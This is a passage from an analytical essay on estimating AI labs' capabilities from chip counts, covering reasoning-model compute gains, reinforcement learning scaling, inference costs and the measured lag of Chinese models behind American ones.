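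For o1 at its high reasoning setting, with GPT-4o as the base, $G$ was about 9 on the science test GPQA Diamond, meaning that a model without reasoning would have needed about nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute to match o1's score. On the earlier estimates for GPT-4o, that is 0.9 to $4.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, nearly the same range as for GPT-4.5's training run. OpenAI probably reached o1's score with less than 20% more training compute than it used for GPT-4o.

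Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests and on Anthropic's Claude models. The gains ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. Much of that range comes from guesses about which model was built on which. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, and the Claude figure assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Later GPT models also had better pre-training methods, so the fitted curve attributes too much of their improvement to compute and may underestimate the gain from reasoning.

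The gain also varies by skill. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at its longest thinking setting, had a gain four times higher on a mathematics competition test than on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning made essentially no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked, and it barely helped with creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Mathematics and code are easier to train on because a computer can check the answers. An analyst who applies a flat factor of 10 for reasoning will therefore overrate a rival at some tasks and underrate it at others.

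### A running cost counted as a training gain

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the gain from reinforcement learning from the gain from longer answers. Each contributed about half. The two gains multiply, so a tenfold total means roughly threefold from each.

The objection is that a lab pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone uses the model. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Even without it, the model wrote two to three times as many as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the half that Epoch AI credited to training also depends on spending each time the model is used. Epoch AI listed this among its caveats.

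In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of Oxford plotted the scores of both Claude models against the length of their answers. At the same answer length, the older model scored only slightly lower than the newer one, so most of the improvement came from using up to 30 times as many tokens. He estimated that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than their base models and 30 times as much to run at full strength.

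The tenfold gain therefore can't simply go into $r$, the factor for training efficiency in a chip-based estimate. A lab with ten times the effective training compute could offer its better model to everyone at the usual cost, while a lab whose gain comes from longer answers needs many more chips to serve the same number of users. The analyst can also count the gain twice, because any $r$ calculated from scores at a long thinking setting already includes it. The safest comparison uses scores from both labs' models at similar answer lengths.

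### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's releases show that pre-training compute can be a poor guide to capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times more pre-training compute than the one before, a trend that would have put GPT-5 at about $10^{27}$ FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

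Epoch AI explains the drop with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new reasoning methods could match its performance with the same $2 million of post-training and only $20 million of pre-training. This tenfold saving in pre-training is the compute-equivalent gain, used to make a cheaper model instead of a better one. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the gain is based on limited data and that the gain varies by benchmark.

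OpenAI could in principle have applied those methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, the chips for experiments and the training tasks, since experiments on larger models are slower and cost more. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw that as a disaster. These are outsiders' reconstructions, and OpenAI has not published the compute for either model.

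Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. It cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training in eight months, and further increases would then substantially raise total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

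### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

The published figures are consistent with a rapid rise in the compute used for reinforcement learning relative to pre-training. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the experimental version of R1, took 3.75% as much compute as pre-training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). In July 2025 xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If Grok 4's total of roughly $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP was split evenly, its reinforcement learning alone took about as much compute as GPT-4.5's entire training run. Ord thought in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not yet using quite as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, but were probably close.

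The clearest case from 2026 is Cursor, a smaller company that makes a programming tool. It scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on an unchanged base model and reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training had used more compute than the base model's pre-training. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a later version started from Kimi K2.5, an openly released model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot had already done most of the pre-training, so an analyst who counted only Cursor's share would have greatly underestimated the model's compute. Any lab in any country that can download a strong model can do the same.

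Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, say that major capability gains now come from scaling up reinforcement learning. They were defending their own forecast, but the disclosures from xAI and Cursor suggest the same.

No public compute estimates exist for the closed models of 2026. In July of that year, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run. Its *Data Insights* put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September, but nobody outside the two companies knows which took more FLOP, and the prediction about GPT-6 can't be checked. Companies mostly publish ratios. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the new training recipe matches the capability of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, and it plots the gains from reinforcement learning against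 training steps, but it gives no FLOP figure for either. Any estimate of $r$ that uses a closed 2026 model as its reference therefore depends on a guess about that model's compute.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

OpenAI's launch chart for o1 plotted scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, against reinforcement learning compute in one panel and inference-time compute in the other. A hundredfold increase in inference-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten for the same gain, so a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves scores as much as a 100-fold increase in inference-time compute.

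Later models roughly fit this pattern. Scores rose from about 26% to 88% across o1 and then o3 as the amount of reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance.

These returns took little extra compute while reinforcement learning was a small part of training. If it uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. Once it equals pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expects another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which gains will no longer come from small increases in total compute.

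Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives reasons to doubt the 10,000-fold figure. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose compute axes originally had no numbers, and labs had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was such a small part of the budget. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments at far smaller scales than o1 and o3, a newer recipe gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning as GRPO, an older method. If frontier labs have improved as much, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would now be worth about as much as a tenfold increase in inference.

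Controlled studies explain why one slope won't work for every lab. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 chip-hours, fitted S-shaped curves to scores as compute grew. Different methods levelled off at different scores, and some that scored higher with little compute fell behind when the study extrapolated their curves to large amounts. The early part of a run predicted the final score well for the study's own recipe, ScaleRL.

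Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that the accuracy of such predictions depended on the training data and the kind of task. They trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse. High spending on reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence of ability outside the subjects a lab trained for.

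### Trading inference for training

A lab that can't afford a larger training run can let its model think for longer. Ord cites two studies, one of them on board games, that found it takes about 1,000 times more inference compute to match the gain from 100 times more training compute. Written as a formula, an increase in inference by a factor $I$ is worth an increase in training compute by

$$T = I^{2/3}$$

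Using 10 times as many tokens per answer improves a model about as much as 4.6 times the training compute, and using 30 times as many improves it about as much as 9.7 times the training compute. The second figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the total gain from reasoning. This supports Ord's view that longer answers explain most of that gain, but the rule behind these figures is too rough to prove it.

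With Ord's slope for reinforcement learning, multiplying compute in that stage by $R$ is worth multiplying pre-training compute by only $T = R^{1/3}$. A tenfold increase would be worth about 2.2 times the pre-training compute, and matching the hundredfold jump between GPT generations would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI claimed in September 2025 that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pre-training, while Ord's rule makes it worth a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI's claim describes the first increases, which took little compute. Ord's figure is the more cautious choice for a lab that already spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. Doubling the slope would raise the value of a tenfold increase to 4.6.

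More inference compute can make up for less training only up to a point. Scores on some tests stop rising well below 80% however long the model thinks. Models can't do some other tasks at all, including many long software tasks according to Epoch AI, until reinforcement learning has taught them how. Ord and Epoch AI agree that reinforcement learning matters largely because it helps models make good use of long answers.

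A lab can also spend inference compute on many separate attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$, the chance of solving a problem in one try, is 1%, a hundred tries give a 63% chance of success, provided that someone can recognise the right answer, but no number of tries helps if $p$ is zero. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often raised the share of problems solved at the first try and lowered the share solved within 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics. The average number of distinct strategies the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved at first, training raised both shares, with the share solved within 1,024 tries rising from 34% to 51%. So the value of extra attempts has to be measured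 for each model, and outsiders can do that only if they have access to it.

### Whether the cost of long answers lasts

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied the tokens that models used on three benchmarks by historical token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They looked mainly at models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year, but the cost of running the highest-scoring model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because successive top models were larger and reasoned for longer.

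On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost of the test fixed cut the rate of progress by about half, based on 53 data points. Among the seven record-holders it made no difference, but seven points are too few to be strong evidence. Holding cost fixed had a much smaller effect on the coding and mathematics tests. For coding, the 90% interval on the yearly fall in price runs from 0.7-fold to 32-fold, so the data are consistent with no fall at all.

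Ord worries that if record-setting models gain new abilities mostly by writing longer answers, each advance adds a cost that recurs with every use. Epoch AI replies that this cost falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. After allowing for its higher price per token, the cost had fallen about 3-fold in eight months, or 5-fold a year. Epoch AI concedes that part of the decline may be illusory, because small distilled models do better on benchmarks than in real use.

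A second dispute is about longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that charts of the growing length of tasks AI can complete leave out what the work costs. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared that cost with the cost of a human doing the same job. The ratio had not risen across successive leading models, measured at the task length each completes half the time. Capping the AI's spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in task length. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* attributes the disagreement to definitions. A task that takes a person ten times as long will normally take a model more tokens too, and that alone doesn't mean the model's success depends on extra thinking.

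Redwood's evidence covers software tasks, and Gundlach and colleagues' covers short test questions, so both can be right. For a rival behind the frontier, the falling price matters more. If the rival matches a capability a year after the leader first showed it, each answer may cost a fifth to a tenth of what the leader first paid.

### Copies and single answers

A chip stock limits how many copies of a model a rival can run at once, and it limits them in direct proportion. If $N_s$ chips serve the model, each with peak speed $s$ and utilisation $u$, and every copy writes $v$ tokens a second at a cost of $q$ FLOP per token, then

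$$\text{copies} = \frac{N_s \times s \times u}{q \times v}$$

This example uses the earlier stock of 200,000 H100-equivalents and a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters. At 4 FLOP per active parameter, generating a token takes about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP. If each copy generates 50 tokens a second and chips run at 10% utilisation, because generating text keeps them less busy than pre-training does, each chip runs about 13.5 copies. The table divides the stock between training and serving for 90 days, with training at 33% utilisation. Lost months are calculated on the scale of Ho and colleagues, where a tenfold cut in compute delays progress by about eight months.

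| Chips training | Chips serving | Training compute (FLOP) | Progress lost (months) | Copies running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0 | $5.1 \times 10^{26}$ | 0 | 0 |
| 180,000 | 20,000 | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | 0.4 | 270,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | $2.6 \times 10^{26}$ | 2.5 | 1.4 million |
| 20,000 | 180,000 | $5.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 8.4 | 2.4 million |

Moving from the second row to the last gives nine times as many copies of a model that is about eight months less advanced. The figures in the training column are also too high if the lab does much reinforcement learning. At 10% utilisation during reinforcement learning, which is within Epoch AI's range, a lab that split its FLOP equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning would get about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP from 100,000 chips, less than half the figure in the table.

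A single answer needs almost none of this compute. If the example model wrote 43 million tokens, as many as o4-mini used on FrontierMath, it would take one chip about 18 hours, or 100 chips eleven minutes. Rivals with 2,000 and 200,000 chips could get the same score with the same model, and a rival that downloaded an open model could do so without training anything. For very long answers, time becomes the limit before chips do. One copy running at 50 tokens a second needs 23 days to write 100 million tokens, however many chips are available. Running several copies in parallel on one problem partly avoids this limit, as Meta does in Muse Spark's strongest mode, but each added copy uses more chip capacity.

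The number of copies is uncertain. The same chips would run a tenth as many copies of a model with ten times as many active parameters, and long documents slow chips down in ways the formula leaves out. Serving efficiency also improves quickly. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An analyst who reused last year's number of copies per H100-equivalent would underestimate the total by a factor of about 1.8.

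Comparisons between two countries avoid most of these errors. If both run the same model equally well, a country with a seventh of the serving chips can run a seventh as many copies. Having a seventh of the training compute sets it back about seven months, which it could make up through better methods or distillation.

A lab can shift its chips between training and serving within days. When the training run ends, the lab can use all 200,000 chips for serving and run 2.7 million copies of the model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) adds that labs may use inference inside their own training programmes instead of selling it. Counting a rival's customers would miss copies used this way, but the rival's chip stock still limits how many it can run.

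## Checking the estimate against the measured gap between American and Chinese models

Outsiders can check an estimate made from chips by testing the models a rival releases, though they can't see how many copies it runs for its own purposes. If the chips imply that China's best models should be a year behind America's, and tests put them six months behind, the analyst has either miscounted the chips or underrated how much capability Chinese labs get from them. The check is only as accurate as the measured lag, and published figures for 2026 range from two to nine months.

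### Reading a lag off an index

Every leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those figures date from around the end of 2025.

A Chinese model's lag is the number of months between its release and that of the earliest American model that scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on 18 November 2025, so Kimi was five months behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released 13 days before Kimi, scored 149.9. OpenAI had released GPT-5, which scored 150.0, in August 2025, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. The two Chinese models' lags differ by three months, although their scores differ by only 1.7 points, well inside the margin of error for either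 model.

The other method divides the gap in scores by the speed of the frontier, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. At 14 points a year, the 7.8-point gap between them equals almost seven months of progress. This method gives a longer lag for Kimi because the trend line crossed Kimi's score in about September 2025, but no American lab released a model above it until November.

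Epoch AI's most optimistic figure for China depends on the method used. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. But the average gap in scores was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. An earlier edition gave an average lag of three months and an average gap of 7 points. These figures are therefore weak evidence that China has narrowed the gap from seven months to four.

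Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so comparing open models with closed ones largely means comparing Chinese models with American ones. Counting China's closed models changes little. In late 2025, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 and Moonshot's open Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6.

### Public and private tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of test matters. In April 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weighted the five fields equally and fitted the same kind of curve as Ho and colleagues, but without the steepness term and with single tasks in place of whole benchmarks. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and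 GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw any results, and most of the disagreement comes from tests that DeepSeek left out.

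| Test | Available to the public | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

The two software tests are useful to compare because they cover the same field. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public test and by 16 on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. DeepSeek may have trained on material similar to the public test, or PortBench may be harder and separate strong models better. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. ChinaTalk argues that China is closest to the United States in agentic coding,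 in which a model writes, runs and corrects programs on its own, but the PortBench result suggests that this closeness may be partly limited to public tests.

On CAISI's three mathematics tests all three models were already near the top, with scores between 92% and 100%.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, and found a shorter lag. NDTV reports that the institute found V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four to seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The two government institutes' estimates for V4 Pro differ by at least a month, and much of the lag they measured may come from the tests they chose.

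The smallest gap comes from Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from different models. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7% by March 2026, when Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The percentage means very little because the ranking's zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual chess-style rating formula, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Arena is also a poor guide to the skills that worry governments, because an answer can be popular without being difficult to produce.

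### Cyber security, Kimi K3 and the nine-month figure

An average lag across many fields can greatly understate the lag in one of them. On CAISI's cyber test of 285 difficult security puzzles, V4 Pro scored 32%, Opus 4.6 46% and GPT-5.5 71%. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the puzzles and estimated the rest statistically, so the 32% is less certain than its other scores. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment also placed Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, significantly below the newest American models in cyber capability, without giving a figure in months.

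In late November 2026, several reports suggested that the lag might grow to nine months. Tom's Hardware starts from a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were three to six months behind, and argues that tighter rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine. This is a projection, and nobody has yet measured a nine-month lag in 2026. The article also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

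Tom's Hardware also cites the Artificial Analysis index, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. This gap can't be compared directly with earlier ones because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, which pushed Chinese models slightly down.

| Measured by | Models that lag | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
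| Epoch AI | Chinese | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, any country | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| DeepSeek's own tests, in CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3 | Autumn 2026 | 6–7 |

A fair reading of these figures is that the gap in 2026 is six to eight months. This range leaves out DeepSeek's own figure of two months, because DeepSeek chose the tests, and relies less on the open-weight figure, because the matching gap in scores is closer to seven months.

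The lag also depends on when in a cycle someone measures it. In SemiAnalysis's account, a frontier lab pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. SemiAnalysis measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, and found that the time halved from one era to the next. The gap to the newest model could still have stayed the same, because the leaders have usually released better models by the time anyone matches the one that opened the era.

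### From the lag back to efficiency

The Institute for Progress compared the measured lag with the lag expected from chips alone. According to ChinaTalk, it started from a 16-fold American advantage in compute available to the top labs and used the historical relation between compute and capability to calculate that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, leaving it close to the measured one.

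The arithmetic behind this takes two lines. Let $R$ be the compute ratio, $L_0$ the lead in months that compute alone should give, and $G$ the yearly growth of effective compute at the frontier. A lead of $L_0$ months is worth a factor of $R$, so

$$G = R^{12/L_0} = 16^{12/13} \approx 13$$

Effective compute at the frontier would then grow about 13-fold a year. If tests show a lag of $L$ months, the rival's effective compute is lower by a factor of $G^{L/12}$, and its efficiency relative to the leaders is

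$$r = \frac{R}{G^{L/12}}$$

For a lag of 6.5 months, the denominator is 4, so $r = 16/4 = 4$. Chinese labs get as much capability from their chips as American labs would get from four times as many. 80,000 Hours similarly likens distillation to having four times as many chips.

Small changes in the lag change the efficiency factor a lot. A four-month lag gives 6.8, an eight-month lag gives 2.9, and the projected nine-month lag gives 2.3. For V4 Pro, the tests DeepSeek chose show a two-month lag, which implies a factor of about 10, more than three times what CAISI's eight-month estimate implies. Any flaw in the tests that distorts the lag therefore also distorts the efficiency estimate.

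The result also conflicts with some direct comparisons of labs. In January 2025, Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software, which implied an $r$ of about 0.3. With a 16-fold compute gap and 13-fold yearly growth, that $r$ would put China about 19 months behind, longer than any gap Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Either DeepSeek has improved a great deal relative to the leaders, the compute behind its models was closer to theirs than 16 to 1, or the 13-fold growth rate is too low.

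### Testing the growth rate and the compute ratio

The 13-month estimate looks long compared with others. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, a 16-fold compute advantage corresponds to $0.168 \times \ln 16 \approx 0.47$ units of capability, or ten months of frontier progress. Their slope is uncertain, and its range of 0.12 to 0.20 gives seven to twelve months. At seven months, compute alone would account for the whole measured lag, with none left to attribute to distillation.

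Part of the difference comes from how fast efficiency improves. If training compute grows about 5-fold a year, 13-fold total growth in effective compute leaves only 2.6-fold for better algorithms and data, close to the historical rate for pre-training before 2023. Estimates for recent models are mostly higher. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, effective compute would grow 50-fold a year, and a 16-fold advantage would amount to a lead of eight and a half months.

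The compute ratio is just as uncertain. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3 to 1. At that ratio and 13-fold annual growth, the expected lead is just under eight months. The Institute's ratio of 16 to 1 is still better for comparing labs. The table gives $r$ for both ratios, and for the growth rate of about 26-fold a year implied by Ho and colleagues.

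| Measured lag | 16 to 1, growth 13-fold | 16 to 1, growth 26-fold | 5.3 to 1, growth 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6.8 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 6.5 months | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 8 months | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 9 months | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The Chinese side of the ratio is not known well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two separate estimates of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but treats the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because remote access and smuggling are hard to observe. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's total. If the other two-thirds is held fixed, the uncertainty about smuggling alone puts China's total between 1.6 and 2.9 million. If the Chinese labs'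 compute changed in proportion to that total, the 16 to 1 ratio would become 20 to 1 at the low end or 11 to 1 at the high end, and the efficiency factor of 4 would become 4.9 or 2.7.

Comparing individual models avoids the ratio. Epoch AI's data put GPT-5, from August 2025, at $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, at $5.8 \times 10^{24}$, so GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute. Kimi scored 1.8 points lower, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. After also adjusting for the efficiency any lab would have gained in the 173 days between the two models, $r$ is 2.8 if efficiency improves 10-fold a year and 4.9 if it improves 3-fold. Both are near the Institute's figure of 4. But Epoch AI marks its GPT-5 figure as speculative, and if GPT-5 took half as much compute, the two results would be 1.4 and 2.4.

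### What fills the unexplained months

The calculation gives the size of the gap between chips and capability but not its cause, because $r$ includes everything that raises a Chinese model's score without being counted in the compute ratio.

One possible explanation for the factor of 4, unrelated to skill, is how labs divide their compute. MiniMax put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs than OpenAI did, so a lab like MiniMax would train a model with 2.4 times as much compute as its total research compute suggests. That would account for more than half of the factor of 4 on a logarithmic scale. The effect is only 1.3-fold for Zhipu. Unrecorded chips and heavy use of inference-time compute would also raise $r$.

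tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, split Chinese capability into a home-grown part, made of domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the help that American models give Chinese engineers in their daily work. ChinaTalk's own list is similar, and its author suspects that these channels together are worth more than 6.5 months. Frontier labs pay a premium for the newest data and reinforcement learning environments, and the vendors sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply a few months later. A lab that waits can buy equal training for perhaps a tenth of the price.

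ChinaTalk, like Epoch AI, doubts that Chinese labs are simply better at turning compute into capability. Better methods of their own are therefore unlikely to explain a fourfold advantage, but that doesn't show that distillation explains all of it.

There is little direct evidence on distillation. The Institute calibrated its figure partly on DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1, and a fourfold saving is at the low end of what those experiments showed. In a study cited by the Hindustan Times, one small DeepSeek model rose from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on R1's answers, but a gain on one test can't be converted into months of progress across all fields. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the same article, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which agrees with the Institute's estimates of 6.5 months with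 distillation and 13 without.

If the compute ratio and the growth rate both stay constant, the formula gives a constant lag even without distillation. A steady lag is therefore weak evidence of distillation, though advocates of tougher policy sometimes infer it from one. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a gap of a few months, repeated since early 2025, fits a cycle of distillation and release better than it fits independent innovation. A lag that stayed constant while the compute ratio grew would be better evidence. CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, describes China's shortage of computing power as large and growing. At 13-fold yearly growth, doubling the ratio with $r$ unchanged would add just over three months to the lag. The British institute measured a lag that shrank, so if the shortage did grow that much, Chinese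 labs have become more efficient relative to the leaders or have drawn more from them.

Sokhansanj, a critic of the proposed restrictions, argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) that policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes before they act on it. The table's range of 1.3 to 4 for a 6.5-month lag supports him on that narrow point, because if the low end is right, distillation contributed almost nothing.

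### Models that labs have not released

Release dates understate the American lead if American labs hold back their best models for longer than Chinese labs do. ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese labs rush theirs out, so it adds two months to Epoch AI's seven-month lag. With a nine-month lag, $r$ falls to 2.3. The two months are the author's personal estimate, but the direction of the correction is hard to dispute. An analyst should correct both the measured lag and the compute that goes with it, because an unreleased American model may also have taken more FLOP than any released one.

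### Who benefits from which figure

Nearly every source for these figures has a stake in them. The Institute for Progress is an American policy think tank, and its estimate bears on whether Washington should tighten chip controls and act against distillation. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours use the same estimate to argue that the United States could slow its own AI development without losing the lead. Anthropic credits China's progress to talent, loopholes in export controls and illicit distillation, and the 2028 scenario it favours has tighter controls and less distillation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Anthropic also wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal.

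Anthropic is also the source of the largest counts of distillation. It says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and that Alibaba alone accounted for 151 million exchanges in three months. Outsiders can't check those counts, but Anthropic is unlikely to have invented them outright, because its countermeasures may cost it 5–7% of its revenue. The counts also don't show how many months of progress the firms gained from the messages.

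Several leading Chinese labs dispute that distillation explains their gains, according to Tom's Hardware. China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot "entirely unfounded". Those accusations covered both distillation and the use of restricted American chips in third countries. In talks with the US Commerce Department in July 2026, however, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters.

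Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents show researchers and companies using American models to write training material, and using software to automate the work. They are better evidence that the practice is widespread than any company's accusation. But most of this evidence concerns smaller models for practical use, and Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

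ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade the company's AI division to distil outside models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased his reason as a belief that distillation lets a company keep closing the gap with the leader but makes it hard to pass the leader. Another report said he feared the White House. If LatePost is right, a Chinese executive with no motive to flatter Anthropic thought distillation effective enough to need banning.

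### A test that has begun

The defences that American labs introduced in the autumn of 2026 could show how much distillation matters. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90–99% cut in the data that distillers collect. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If distillation is worth 6.5 months and the defences hold, the lag should grow from six or seven months towards 13 as Chinese labs use up the data they have already gathered. If the lag hardly changes, most of the factor of 4 came from something other than distillation.

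The tighter American rules on renting chips came in the same months as the new defences, so a longer lag in 2027 could come from either change. Differences between fields may help to separate them. According to ChinaTalk, hiding a model's reasoning protects best where all the value is in the reasoning, as in a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. A model working on a programmer's own machine still exposes every file it edits and every test it runs, and a rival can train on that record. Fewer chips would slow Chinese labs in every field, while the new defences should slow them more in mathematics than in coding.

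## A worked estimate for a rival with a known number of chips

The rival in this example is invented, but its numbers resemble those of real labs. It has about 1 million H100-equivalents, and the analyst is 90% sure the true figure is between 0.7 and 1.5 million. The rival trains its best model in a single 90-day run on 10% to 40% of those chips. The chips reach 25% to 45% of their peak speed, and the rival is between 0.3 and 4 times as efficient as the leading lab.

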